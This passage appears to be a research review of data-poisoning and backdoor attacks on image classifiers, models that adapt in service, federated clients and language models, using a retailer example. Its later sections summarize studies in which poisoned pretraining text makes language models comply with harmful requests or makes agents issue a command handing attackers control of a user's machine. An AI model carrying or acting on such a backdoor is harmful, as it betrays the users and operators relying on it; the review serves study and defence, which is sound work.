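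In *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, Saha, Tejankar and colleagues (2021) pasted a small square, the trigger, onto half the images of one category in ImageNet-100, a dataset of 100 categories. They altered about 650 images, or 0.5% of the data. They repeated the attack with ten categories and, unlike Sheng and colleagues, also tested the trigger on clean models. The table shows how many of about 4,950 test images from other categories were classified into the attacker's category when they carried the trigger.

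| Method | Clean model | Poisoned model | Share for poisoned model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MoCo v2 | 23 | 461 | 9% |
| BYOL | 15 | 1,442 | 29% |
| MSF | 13 | 830 | 17% |
| Jigsaw | 47 | 58 | 1% |
| RotNet | 49 | 63 | 1% |

The first three methods learn by matching altered copies of an image. Jigsaw and RotNet instead learn by solving puzzles, such as working out how far an image is rotated, and the attack barely affected them. However, they aren't practical alternatives, because their accuracy on clean images was only about 20%, compared with 50% to 62% for the others.

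Saha and colleagues suggest that the network learns to detect the trigger because it looks almost the same in both copies, and associates it with the category because the trigger appears in no other category. They also tested whether the network instead links the trigger to the category when only one copy contains it. With the trigger in only one copy, the count for MoCo v2 fell from 461 to 52. Poisoning a random 5% of images across all categories lowered accuracy on triggered images by only about 5 points, which supports the point that a trigger has to favor one category.

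The attack could reduce accuracy even when it failed to produce the intended answer. With Rottweiler as the target category and MSF as the method, accuracy on images with the trigger was 53.9% for the clean model and 38.8% for the poisoned one, yet the poisoned model did not label more of them "Rottweiler". The additional misclassified images may have gone to similar categories. In a larger test with 1,000 categories and MoCo v2, the five categories that received the most triggered images were all dog breeds. An owner who looks only for a surge in one category could miss this effect.

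Li, Pang and colleagues (2022), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning*, explain the association mathematically. Suppose that the features of a triggered image are a mixture of the clean image's features $f(x)$ and the trigger's features $f(r)$:

$$f(x_*) = (1-\alpha) f(x) + \alpha f(r)$$

Training increases the similarity between this image and its altered copy, which has the clean part $x^+$ and the trigger $r^+$. Multiplying out the similarity gives

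$$(1-\alpha)^2 f(x)^\top f(x^+) + \alpha^2 f(r)^\top f(r^+) + \alpha(1-\alpha)\left[f(x)^\top f(r^+) + f(r)^\top f(x^+)\right]$$

The first term matches the kettle with itself, and the second matches the sticker with itself. The last term matches the kettle with the sticker, so training pulls their features together. If $\alpha = 0.3$, the first two terms have weights of 0.49 and 0.09, and each product in the last has a weight of 0.21. With a very weak or very strong trigger, the last term is close to zero. In the experiments, the attack's success rate rose to 100% as the trigger became stronger and then fell to 0, whereas in ordinary labeled training it stayed near 100%.

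With 1% of the data poisoned by a nearly invisible trigger, the attack's success rate ranged from 61.9% to 85.3% on CIFAR-10, from 42.3% to 83.9% on CIFAR-100, and from 20.4% to 39.2% on ImageNet-100. The paper's headline figure of 99% requires a much stronger trigger at test time than in the training images. For CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100, 1% is also a lot for an attacker to poison, since it equals about one whole category.

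The backdoor can also outlast a change of task. Li and colleagues trained a feature extractor on poisoned CIFAR-100 images, and then trained a classifier for CIFAR-10 on top of it. Its accuracy was 55.7% on clean images and 20.5% on triggered ones. (In Wang, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *DSBA*, the attacker trains the feature extractor too, which makes it a case of a dishonest model supplier.)

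### Clustering

Clustering sorts images into groups without using labels at any stage. In *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering*, Zhou, Zhuo and colleagues (2026) attacked methods that match two altered copies of each image and also require both copies to fall into the same group. The trigger first gives the poisoned images similar features, and the grouping step then reinforces that similarity by keeping the images together.

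The researchers tested poisoning rates of 5%, 10%, 15% and 20% on collections of 13,000 to 19,500 images, so even the lowest rate meant poisoning at least 650 images. In one set of tests, they gave each category its own trigger during training, then put mismatched triggers on test images. The attack substantially worsened the grouping of triggered images, though the size of the effect varied by collection.

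This is weaker evidence for targeted backdoors than the other experiments provide. Zhou and colleagues measured how far the quality of the groups fell, not how often an image was put in the group the attacker wanted. They also used the true categories to decide which images got which trigger, although the attacker in their threat model has no labels.

The table compares the share of data in each kind of attack. The outcomes aren't directly comparable because the experiments used different triggers and images.

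| Setting | Share of all training data | Share of the attacked category | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Semi-supervised, Shejwalkar and colleagues | 0.2% | 2% on CIFAR-10, 20% on CIFAR-100 | Over 80% success in most tests |
| Self-supervised, Saha and colleagues | 0.5% | 50% | 9% to 29% success on average, for methods that match copies |
| Self-supervised, Li and colleagues | 1% | 10% on CIFAR-10, about 100% on the others | 20% to 85% success |
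| Model adaptation on Office-Home, Sheng and colleagues | Up to about 2.5% with true categories | Up to 100% | 49% to 87% success |
| Clustering, Zhou and colleagues | 5% to 20% | One or several categories | Worse grouping of triggered images |

### What the contractor could achieve with 500 kettles

The contractor's share of the kettles, almost a third, is probably a better guide to the risk than its share of the whole dataset, because ordinary kettles weaken the link between the sticker and the category. When Saha and colleagues poisoned all the images of a category instead of half, the count for MoCo v2 rose from 461 to 1,683. When they poisoned about 5% of the category, or 0.05% of the data, the count was close to that of a clean model.

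A small sticker is also a weaker trigger than a pattern that covers the whole photo. Li and colleagues tested a small patch on CIFAR-10 images. It did no better than chance in a fixed corner, but succeeded 33% to 53% of the time at random positions. A sticker on a real kettle would change position from photo to photo, which favors the contractor.

The contractor should therefore expect a success rate below the 62.5% and 89.3% that Sheng and colleagues measured from product shots, perhaps well below. But even a modest rate could be useful. If the sticker worked on 20% of heater photos and the contractor could submit ten different photos of a recalled heater, the chance that at least one would pass as a kettle would be $1 - 0.8^{10}$, or 89%. This assumes that the photos succeed or fail independently, which is optimistic for photos of the same heater. The retailer can reduce the risk by not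 letting one supplier provide most of a sensitive category and by not accepting repeated attempts at the same product.

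## Poisoned inputs when a model adapts in service

Sheng and colleagues expected backdoors to be harder to plant in a model that adapts online, but far more people have access to such a model. Suppose the retailer puts its classifier in a phone app that identifies products, and lets it keep adapting to the photos customers take. Every customer then supplies training data, and nobody at the retailer can inspect it before the model adapts to it.

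A doctored photo sent to a fixed model can, at worst, cause a wrong answer about that photo. If the model adapts in service, the same photo can also change the answers other users get. Many methods recompute batch-normalization statistics for each batch, so one photo can distort the results for the rest of its batch. That effect ends with the batch, but if the method also adjusts the weights, as Tent does to minimize entropy, the change carries over to later users.

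### One extreme photo in a batch of five

Batch normalization turns a signal $z$ into $z' = (z - \text{center})/\text{spread}$, where the center and spread are normally the batch's mean and standard deviation. Suppose one signal is stronger for kettles than for heaters, and the classifier labels a photo "kettle" whenever $z'$ is above 0. Five customers send photos with signals of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. An attacker then replaces the photo whose signal is 5 with one whose signal is 20. The table shows what happens to the photo whose signal is 4, which is of a kettle.

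| Batch and statistics | Center | Spread | $z'$ | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest batch, mean | 3 | 1.41 | 0.71 | Kettle |
| Attacked batch, mean | 6 | 7.07 | −0.28 | Heater |
| Attacked batch, median | 3 | 7.68 | 0.13 | Kettle |
| Attacked batch, fixed statistics | 3 | 1.41 | 0.71 | Kettle |

The customer's photo and the network's weights are the same in every row. In the second row, all four unpoisoned photos fall below 0, so the model classifies them all as heaters.

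The third row shows the defense in *MedBN* (Park, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), which replaces the mean with the median. The paper proves that a single input can move the mean by any amount, while the median stays within the range of values from the clean inputs as long as attackers supply less than half the batch. The kettle only just survives, because the spread is still an average of squared distances, which the extreme photo inflates. Park and colleagues also tried a median for the spread, which defended well but greatly reduced accuracy.

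Real batches are larger, and in a batch of 200 the photo at 20 would move the mean by less than 0.1. The fixed range of pixel values also limits how extreme a signal can get, so an attacker usually needs several photos. However, a network has many normalization layers, and a shift in one changes the input to the next.

### An insider who can see the whole batch

Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, gave the attacker the most access. Their attacker knows the model's current weights and can read the other photos in the batch, as a malicious employee might. The attacker can't alter those photos and never sees the training data. The attack works as follows:

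1. Choose another user's photo and the wrong category it should get.
2. Run the batch through a copy of the model, with the attacker's own images included.
3. Calculate how changes to the attacker's images would affect the answer for the chosen photo.
4. Make the most useful changes and repeat.

The researchers tested the attack on ImageNet-C, a collection of photos altered with noise, blur, fog and other corruptions. When 10 of the 200 images in a batch were malicious, the model gave the intended wrong answer for the chosen photo more than 92% of the time. Some variants of the attack lowered accuracy for the whole batch, while others kept the other answers correct to make the attack harder to notice. The main tests did not restrict how the malicious images looked, but the attack also worked when they were disguised.

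In most of these experiments, the attacker ignored the weight update when designing the images and relied only on the shared batch statistics, so they didn't need to know which adaptation method the service used. Wu and colleagues found that it helped to start from a model trained to resist small image changes and to blend the batch statistics with the ones stored from training. They also point out that methods that adapt to one input at a time and predict each independently avoid the problem, though these methods are usually less accurate.

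### Ten photos prepared in advance

Adapting to one input at a time is safe only if the changes to the model are undone after each input. *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models* (Cong, He and colleagues, 2023) describes attacks on two methods that process single images but keep the changes. One of them, TTT, trains the network on a second task, predicting whether an image has been rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. In service, it trains the network on this task with each new photo before classifying the photo. Ten poisoned images, designed to make the rotation predictions wrong, lowered the accuracy of one TTT model from 76.20% to 41.83%.

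The attacker in this study cannot see the model's weights or predictions, but knows the adaptation method and has images similar to the original training data. The attacker trains a substitute model on these images, designs the poisoned images against it, and sends them to the real service. The substitute can be a different type of network from the real model. For DUA, the other single-image method, the attacker needs no substitute, because random noise is enough to disturb the normalization statistics. Against Tent, the attacker designs images that make the substitute's predictions as uncertain as possible.

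The poisoned images did less harm when mixed with clean ones. When a tenth of the stream was poisoned, TTT lost 6.13 points, compared with 34.37 points from the ten images. The model also trains on the clean images, which probably repairs some of the damage. Cong and colleagues tried four defenses, including training on attacked images and reducing the number of color levels, and found none effective.

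### Did the early studies overstate the risk?

Su, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, argue that earlier attacks assumed too much about what an attacker can see and control. A cloud service updates its model on its own machines, so an outsider can't read the current weights, and one customer normally can't see another's photos. An attacker who can see those photos may produce images that disrupt the normalization of one batch without having a lasting effect on the model. Su and colleagues describe the attack by Cong and colleagues as sending all the poison before honest users arrive, which a real attacker can't count on doing.

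Their own attacker knows only the initial weights, which are public for many popular models, and the service's answers to images the attacker submits. The attacker trains a private copy of the model to give the same answers as the real one, then designs poisoned images against this copy. The attacker keeps the images' internal features close to those of ordinary images so that the damage carries over to other people's photos. The high-entropy version of the attack makes the copy spread its predicted probability across the wrong categories, while the low-entropy version makes it concentrate that probability on one wrong category.

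The main test used CIFAR10-C, a set of small, corrupted photos in ten categories, at the highest level of corruption. The attacker supplied half of the images, in poisoned batches spaced evenly between honest ones. The table gives the share of honest photos that each method misclassified. Without adaptation, the model misclassified 43.8%.

| Method | How it limits bad updates | No attack | High-entropy attack | Low-entropy attack |
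| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tent | Changes only the normalization layers | 19.7% | 73.9% | 54.1% |
| RPL | Uses a loss that tolerates wrong labels | 21.0% | 72.4% | 52.0% |
| EATA | Skips unsure inputs, penalizes forgetting | 18.0% | 29.7% | 45.2% |
| TTAC | Matches features to the source data's | 17.4% | 18.7% | 34.0% |
| SAR | Filters inputs, seeks stable weights | 18.9% | 24.6% | 26.8% |
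| CoTTA | Averages weights over time, restores some | 16.5% | 17.5% | 18.1% |
| ROID | Keeps mixing in the source weights | 16.4% | 17.0% | 19.1% |

Tent's error rose from less than half that of the unadapted model to far above it. The error of CoTTA and ROID stayed below 20% under all seven attacks in this test, including five older ones. When the attacker instead concentrated its images in a short period, their highest errors were 20.9% and 20.1%, less than half that of the unadapted model.

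The earlier attacks became much weaker under these rules. The researchers modified the attack by Wu and colleagues to use only the initial weights and the attacker's own photos. The modified attack raised Tent's error to 26.0% and raised the error of each of the other six methods by less than 1.5 percentage points. One older attack slightly reduced Tent's error, to 18.6%.

But these results don't show that every service is safe. The test kept poisoned and honest photos in separate batches, so it didn't measure how photos in the same batch directly influence each other, which was the main weakness that Wu and colleagues exploited. A service that mixes customers' photos in a batch still has that weakness. Hiding the live weights gave little protection. Images designed against the private copy raised Tent's error to 73.9%, compared with 73.6% for images designed with access to the live weights.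 Images designed with only the initial weights, and no feedback from the service, still raised it to 63.0%.

The test favored the attacker by letting them poison half of the stream, a share that few customers of a popular app could supply. Tent's highest error was 39.2% when 10% of the stream was poisoned, slightly lower than without adaptation, and 62.2% when 20% was poisoned. The attacker could also change each pixel by up to 30% of its full range, which would be easier to see in a clear photo than in a corrupted one.

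### When an attacked model still beats a frozen one

On ImageNet-C, adaptation reduced errors even under attack. The unadapted model misclassified 82.1% of the photos. Tent misclassified 63.5% without an attack and 78.0% under the strongest evenly spaced attack. Attacks raised ROID's error rate from 53.4% to at most 59.9%.

Tent's result depends heavily on the frozen model's error, and 82.1% is easy to beat. Few businesses would want to run either model. On CIFAR100-C, which has 100 categories, Tent did worse than the frozen model even without an attack, misclassifying 60.3% of the photos compared with 46.2%. The high-entropy attack raised Tent's error to 92.1%, while CoTTA's error stayed between 32.1% and 32.8%. An operator who saw Tent fail without an attack might suspect an attacker when the method itself was the problem.

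The choice of method therefore matters at least as much as the choice to adapt. The retailer should compare its frozen model with two or three adaptation methods on its own photos, with and without poisoned inputs, and reject any method whose error under attack is higher than the frozen model's. Based on these results, plain Tent is a poor choice for a public app, and CoTTA and ROID are sensible candidates.

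A second study, *R.I.P* (2024), describes a simple attack that works without knowledge of the model's internals. The attack raised the average error on every dataset tested. CoTTA and EATA, two of the earliest methods, resisted it best, which supports CoTTA's ranking but not every other one. However, the low-entropy attack by Su and colleagues raised EATA's error from 18.0% to 45.2%, so EATA's resistance seems to depend on the kind of attack.

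### Four protective practices

To find out why some methods resist better, Su and colleagues started with plain entropy minimization and added protective practices.

- A confidence threshold stops the model from learning from doubtful inputs. They used only predictions with an entropy below $0.05 \log K$. With ten categories, this is about 98% confidence.
- Augmentation alters copies of each photo and trains the model to give them the same answer as the original. The alterations can disrupt a carefully designed pattern.
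- Weight averaging keeps a second, slower copy of the model and uses it to guide training. At every update, the slow copy keeps 99.9% of its own weights and takes 0.1% from the fast one:

$$\bar\theta \leftarrow 0.999\,\bar\theta + 0.001\,\theta$$

- Random restoration resets each weight to its source value with a probability of 1% at every update. After 69 updates, about half the weights have gone back at least once.

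The table shows the error on honest CIFAR10-C photos under attack.

| Practices added to entropy minimization | Low-entropy attack | High-entropy attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 54.1% | 73.9% |
| Threshold | 46.2% | 35.9% |
| Threshold and augmentation | 24.0% | 20.1% |
| Threshold, augmentation and averaging | 20.2% | 19.8% |
| Random restoration only | 29.7% | 50.7% |
| All four | 20.4% | 20.3% |

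The threshold helped a lot against images the model was unsure about, but much less against images it classified confidently. Park and colleagues saw the same weakness when they put 40 malicious images in a batch of 200 (20%). After two existing filters had removed the inputs the model was unsure about, malicious images still made up at least 15% of the rest.

Adding augmentation produced the largest further improvement. Averaging then brought a small one, although this doesn't show how well it would work alone, because the researchers added it last. Random restoration helped by itself but brought no benefit on top of the other three. (*R.I.P* partly credits EATA's resilience to its not training on augmented copies, so augmentation may not help against every attack.)

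Averaging also works better against a short attack than a long one. The slow copy has taken on only about 1% of the change after ten updates, but half of it after about 700, a number a busy app could reach in a day.

### Attacks on a few chosen photos

All the error rates above come from attacks meant to make the model fail for everyone, which an operator would probably notice. The contractor in the earlier example only wanted heaters with a yellow sticker to pass as kettles. In *Sample-Wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-Time Adaptation*, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026) achieved a similarly narrow goal against a model in service, without poisoning any training data beforehand.

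The attacker knows the initial weights but not the adaptation method, and can't see anyone else's photos. The attacker sends images to the service while another user submits a photo that contains the trigger. If the images and the photo land in the same batch, the model assigns the photo to the attacker's chosen category. Photos without the trigger get roughly their usual answers, so the retailer would not see a sudden rise in the number of photos classified as kettles.

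On CIFAR-10-C, the attack succeeded about 90% of the time when the attacker supplied half the inputs. Success averaged about 60% when the attacker's share varied at random between 10% and 50%, and it averaged about 38% when the share was usually close to 10%. This confirms that an attacker can exploit a shared batch without seeing other users' photos, but must supply a lot of the batch. Nguyen and Nguyen list very low attacker participation as a limitation.

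Some existing defenses worked better than others. Filters for doubtful inputs failed because the attacker's images produced more confident predictions than honest images did. With median normalization, the attack still succeeded about 80% of the time. CoTTA, which averages weights, cut the success rate to about 13%, but the rate rose to about 41% when the attacker blurred, cropped and flipped the images before sending them. The attacker hadn't designed the images to defeat CoTTA, so one who knew about it might succeed more often. CoTTA's strong results against attacks on overall accuracy therefore don't guarantee that it will stop an attack on a single item, such as a recalled heater.

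### Devices that share what they learn

Some services adapt a separate copy of the model on each phone or in each branch. In federated learning, each phone or branch, called a client, keeps its data and sends only its weight changes to a central server. The server averages the changes and sends the new model to every client. Customers' photos from different clients are never in the same batch, but poisoned data on one client can still affect the other clients' models through the averaged changes.

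Iftee, Hasan and colleagues (2025), in *FedPoisonTTP*, tested poisoning with ten clients, five of them hostile. The hostile clients poisoned half of each batch, or a quarter of all the images. With Tent as the adaptation method and ordinary averaging of the clients' changes, the honest clients' accuracy fell from 81.2% to 78.0% on CIFAR-10-C and from 68.1% to 55.2% on CIFAR-100-C. Three other ways of combining the changes gave almost the same results.

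CoTTA appeared to do worse than Tent, which would contradict the results of Su and colleagues. With CoTTA, the honest clients' accuracy fell from 81.6% to 74.8% on CIFAR-10-C and from 65.9% to 50.7% on CIFAR-100-C, below the 53.2% they would have had with an unadapted model. Iftee and colleagues attribute this to CoTTA changing more weights. But they also ran the clients without sharing, when hostile clients should not have been able to affect the others. The table shows how many points of accuracy the honest clients lost with and without sharing.

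| Method | CIFAR-10-C, no sharing | CIFAR-10-C, sharing | CIFAR-100-C, no sharing | CIFAR-100-C, sharing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tent | 0.1 | 3.2 | 1.4 | 13.0 |
| CoTTA | 3.3 | 6.8 | 4.5 | 15.3 |

Something other than the attack must explain the losses in the runs without sharing. If it also affected the runs with sharing, the attack itself accounts for losses of about 3.5 and 10.8 points for CoTTA and about 3.1 and 11.6 for Tent. CoTTA would then look about as vulnerable as Tent. A method that resists poison on one server may not resist it across many devices.

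When the researchers cut each client's batch from 200 images to 10, overall accuracy under attack fell from 78.2% to 71.1% on CIFAR-10-C and from 63.5% to 47.0% on CIFAR-100-C. Some of this drop may be unrelated to the attack, because normalization statistics from ten images are unreliable even without poisoning.

### Choices for an operator

The safest choice is not to adapt on live inputs. The retailer could instead store customers' photos, inspect them, and adapt a new version every month. Updating in service makes sense only if conditions change too quickly for that, or if the frozen model is so inaccurate that even an adapted model under attack would be more accurate.

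If the model does adapt in service, the retailer should put each customer's photos in a separate batch so that one person's photos can't affect another's through the normalization statistics. Most customers send only a photo or two, so the app would need to rely mainly on the statistics stored from training. Poison can still spread through shared weights unless each customer has separate weights or the model returns to its starting weights after each customer. Tent changes less than 1% of a model's weights, so the retailer could store a separate set of those weights for each large business customer, but probably not for every phone user.

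Where customers do share a model, the retailer can limit how much each one contributes. A cap of 5% would allow ten photos in a batch of 200. That was enough for the insider in the study by Wu and colleagues, so the cap defends only against outsiders. It should limit each customer's share of the batch, not just the number of photos, because at three in the morning one person's 50 photos could fill most of a batch. The app can still answer that person's questions without learning from the photos. The cap also fails if one person can open twenty accounts.

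The retailer should also keep a frozen copy of the source model, which no customer's photo can change. It can run both models on a fixed set of labeled photos about once an hour, much as Cong and colleagues tracked their models with 1,000 test images. A drop in the adapted model's accuracy means something is wrong, whether or not an attacker caused it.

Such a test would miss an attack on photos with a particular sticker. To detect such an attack, the retailer has to compare the two models' answers on the photos that customers send. It can't investigate every disagreement. On CIFAR10-C, the frozen model was wrong 43.8% of the time and CoTTA 16.5%, so the two must have disagreed on at least 27% of the photos. But the retailer can send a photo to a person whenever the frozen model answers "heater" and the adapted model answers "kettle", since a recalled heater could be dangerous.

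Automatically restoring the frozen copy every night also limits how long any poison can last, but the model must then adapt again each morning. After a suspected attack, the retailer should restore the frozen copy instead of yesterday's adapted model, unless it knows when the attack began.

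## Poisoned text when a language model is trained further

A language model trained on raw text learns to predict the next word, so an attacker who poisons a passage directly sets the answers the model learns from it. With unlabeled photos, the attacker usually has to lead the model into guessing the wrong labels.

Suppose the retailer has a language model that answers customers' questions, and trains it further on 50 million tokens of manuals, suppliers' data sheets and forum posts. One supplier slips in data sheets that say a recalled heater is safe. When the model trains on those sheets, the target after the words "this heater is" is "safe", regardless of what the model predicts.

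### The model learns most from what it least expects

A training step raises a token's score with strength $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave the token, as it does for a pseudo-label. But a pseudo-label is always the category the model favors, so with two categories the strength is at most 0.5. Someone writing the training text can choose a token with a probability of 0.02, which gives a strength of 0.98. The most surprising words therefore have the strongest effect, which is useful if they state new facts and harmful if what they state is false.

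A common safeguard is to drop doubtful examples, such as photos with uncertain pseudo-labels. An owner can't do the same when training a language model further, because dropping passages with surprising words would remove the new product names and recent events that the extra training is meant to teach.

*A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) describes the classic poisoning attack as one in which the attacker alters an example and also changes its label. In raw text, a single edit does both. Fendley and colleagues add that almost all research deals with inserted or replaced text, and that attacks by deletion need more study. A supplier who left every recall notice out of the retailer's manuals would be carrying out a deletion attack.

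### 250 documents, whatever the size of the model

Earlier studies assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training text, which is an unrealistic amount for a large model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, fixed the number of poisoned documents instead. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, on about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and on twice as much text. Each corpus contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. They trained every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

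The backdoor made the model produce gibberish after the trigger. The researchers measured this by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 50 is equivalent to the uncertainty in a choice among 50 equally likely tokens. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, and by the end of training the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest model, which was trained on over 20 times as much clean text.

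The researchers found much the same when they fine-tuned finished chat models on questions and answers, so that the trigger made the models comply with harmful requests. This training does use written answers, so it isn't continued pretraining, but it shows how weak the effect of dataset size can be. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, they fitted the attack success rate to the total number of examples $n$ and the number of poisoned ones $\beta$:

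$$\text{success} \approx 0.86 \cdot n^{-0.86^{\beta}}$$

According to this formula, a success rate of 80% takes about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. The researchers warn that other formulas could fit the same results, so the numbers are only illustrative.

### Why clean text doesn't dilute a trigger

A simplified calculation suggests an explanation. Suppose that $a$ documents continue a certain phrase with one word and $b$ documents continue it with another. If the model gives the first word a probability of $p$, the total loss is

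$$-a\log p - b\log(1-p)$$

which is smallest at $p = a/(a+b)$. If a trigger occurs only in the attacker's documents, then $b = 0$ and the best value of $p$ is 1, even if the owner adds a trillion tokens of text on other subjects.

A false statement without a trigger has competition. If 250 documents call the heater safe and 750 call it dangerous, the best probability for "safe" is 0.25. Here the attacker's share matters, but it is the share of text about that heater, not of the whole corpus. (The calculation ignores how long the model takes to learn, which is probably why 100 documents weren't enough for the gibberish backdoor.)

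The share of the whole corpus matters more for general damage. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained pairs of models with and without poison and compared their perplexity on clean text. They were not testing backdoors. The relative increase $\Delta$ followed a power law in the poisoned share $\varepsilon$:

$$\Delta \approx C\varepsilon^{a}$$

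They prove that if the training objective varies smoothly with the share of poison, the exponent $a$ should normally be 2, so that a tenth of the poison does a hundredth of the damage. But the exponents they measured weren't whole numbers. In a simplified, exactly solvable regression model, the exponent depends on the amount of data per parameter. With one choice of settings, it is 1.33 when data are plentiful, so a tenth of the poison does about a twentieth of the damage, and 0.6 when data are scarce, so a tenth of the poison still does a quarter of the damage. Regression is very different from continued pretraining, so these results may not apply to a large language model trained further on a small specialist corpus.

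### Runs that resumed from an existing model

Continued pretraining starts from a model that has already been trained on a great deal of clean text. The closest experiment by Souly and colleagues used Pythia, an open 6.9-billion-parameter model whose makers published copies saved throughout its training. The researchers loaded a copy from halfway through and continued training it with some poisoned text. In these runs, the backdoor made the model switch from English to German.

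Researchers varied the poisoned share of the training data between 0.1% and 5%. Models that had seen the same number of poisoned samples had similar attack success rates, whatever the share. But when poisoned samples filled a large part of a batch, the attack needed more of them in total. The researchers suspect that the model needs a certain number of successive training steps on poisoned data, and that packing poisoned samples together wastes some of the samples.

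In a second test, the researchers started from copies saved after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 of Pythia's 143,000 batches, and trained each on batches that contained only poison. After four batches, or about 4,100 samples, all three copies had learned the behavior well. Long training on clean text therefore did not protect the model. However, the researchers kept Pythia's original training settings and used the same learning rate for all three copies. The clean text was also of the kind Pythia had been trained on from the start, whereas continued pretraining usually moves a model to a new field.

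Further training on clean text weakened the backdoor, but slowly. In one run, the backdoor's success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, so each further drop of the same size took more steps. A poisoned document at a random position in ordinary pretraining has on average half the corpus after it, whereas one in continued pretraining comes near the end, so less clean text follows to weaken the backdoor.

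Some independent evidence suggests that late text has more influence. Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, ran ten experiments at once while training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 210 billion tokens. In one, they reproduced an earlier poisoning attack in which a trigger makes the model reveal its prompt. In another, they watermarked some of the training text with faint random noise, and could detect the watermarks more easily when they were added later in training. This effect may not hold to the same degree for backdoors.

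A low learning rate makes a model harder to poison. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, cutting the learning rate to a sixteenth raised the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% attack success from 20 to 90. Using a low rate on a specialist corpus may therefore give the model's owner some protection, but the model will learn less from the clean text.

### Agents that run an attacker's command

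Gibberish is easy to notice and does limited harm. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a more serious behavior in agents that operate a computer by typing commands. When the trigger appears, the agent issues a command that would let the attacker run programs on the user's machine.

The researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent in three stages: training on example answers, training on human preferences between answers, and practice on automatically checked command-line tasks. They tried two triggers and two ways of writing the poisoned documents. The table gives the success rates after the last stage, averaged over three runs, for the more effective way of writing the documents.

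| Parameters | Stronger trigger, 32 attempts | Stronger trigger, one attempt | Weaker trigger, 32 attempts | Weaker trigger, one attempt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The paper's headline figure, 92.7%, is the share of requests for which at least one of 32 attempts produced the command. The largest model produced it 50.9% of the time on a single attempt. Hu and colleagues prefer the first measure because a deployed agent may encounter the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. The single-attempt rate is a better estimate of how often the attack succeeds when a user makes one request.

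The two measures together also show that some requests are much riskier than others. If every request had the weaker trigger's average 1.8% chance of success on each attempt, at least one of 32 attempts would succeed for about 44% of requests. The actual figure was 10.5%, so the successes were concentrated in a minority of requests, which an owner who tests only a handful could easily miss.

Unlike the experiments on model adaptation by Sheng and colleagues, this study includes models trained without poison as a control. These models never produced the command, with or without a trigger. The backdoor did not visibly harm ordinary performance. On general benchmarks after pretraining, the 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% with poison and 58.3% without.

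The success rate depended heavily on how the poisoned documents were written. With the less effective kind, the largest model's success rate over 32 attempts was 3.2%, compared with 92.7% for the more effective kind. Success rates also varied between runs, from 24.4% to 83.5% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model with the stronger trigger.

### When 250 documents weren't enough

An attacker needs far more than 250 documents to reach these results. At about 200 tokens per document, 0.1% of the corpus is roughly 500,000 documents. Hu and colleagues also tried 250 documents in five runs covering all three model sizes and both triggers. The success rate after the clean training was 0.0% in every run.

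This doesn't contradict the earlier study, because the 250 documents in that study averaged 1,680 tokens and contained about eight times as much text as the 250 here. They also taught a simpler behavior, and the researchers measured it without any later training stages. The number of documents needed may stay nearly constant across model sizes for one behavior and still be much higher for another.

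The number may not even be constant for the agent backdoor. The next table gives success over 32 attempts with the weaker trigger and 50,000 poisoned documents. Each row is a single run.

| Parameters | Corpus | Poisoned share | Success after clean training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion tokens | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion tokens | 0.025% | 20.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion tokens | 0.01% | 0.8% |

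Neither the number of poisoned documents nor their share of the corpus explains the middle row. The same 1.7-billion-parameter model averaged only 4.0% with about ten times as many poisoned documents in a corpus of 100 billion tokens. Chance differences between runs probably account for much of this, but single runs aren't enough to confirm it.

### Does later clean training remove the backdoor?

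The two studies also seem to disagree about whether further training removes a backdoor. When Souly and colleagues trained their poisoned Pythia models on 2,000 more examples, the backdoor's success rate fell to nearly zero. In the other study, the agents' backdoor remained after three stages of clean training.

The difference probably comes from the content of the clean examples. The 2,000 examples were German questions with English answers, almost the exact opposite of the planted behavior. The agents' clean training covered general instructions, safety and command-line work, and nothing in it contradicted the backdoor. An owner who doesn't know what an attacker has planted can't choose examples that counteract it, so the agents' case is more realistic.

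Later training can even make a backdoor more effective. With the stronger trigger, the 4-billion-parameter model's success rate over 32 attempts averaged 30.2% immediately after pretraining and 92.0% after the first clean stage. Hu and colleagues attribute the increase to the model learning the format in which agents receive requests. The retailer may therefore miss a backdoor if it tests its language model only after continued pretraining, before teaching the model to hold conversations.

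### Count and share in a specialist corpus

The share that an attacker's documents make up follows from their number $N$, their average length $L$ and the size of the corpus $T$:

$$\text{share} = \frac{N \times L}{T}$$

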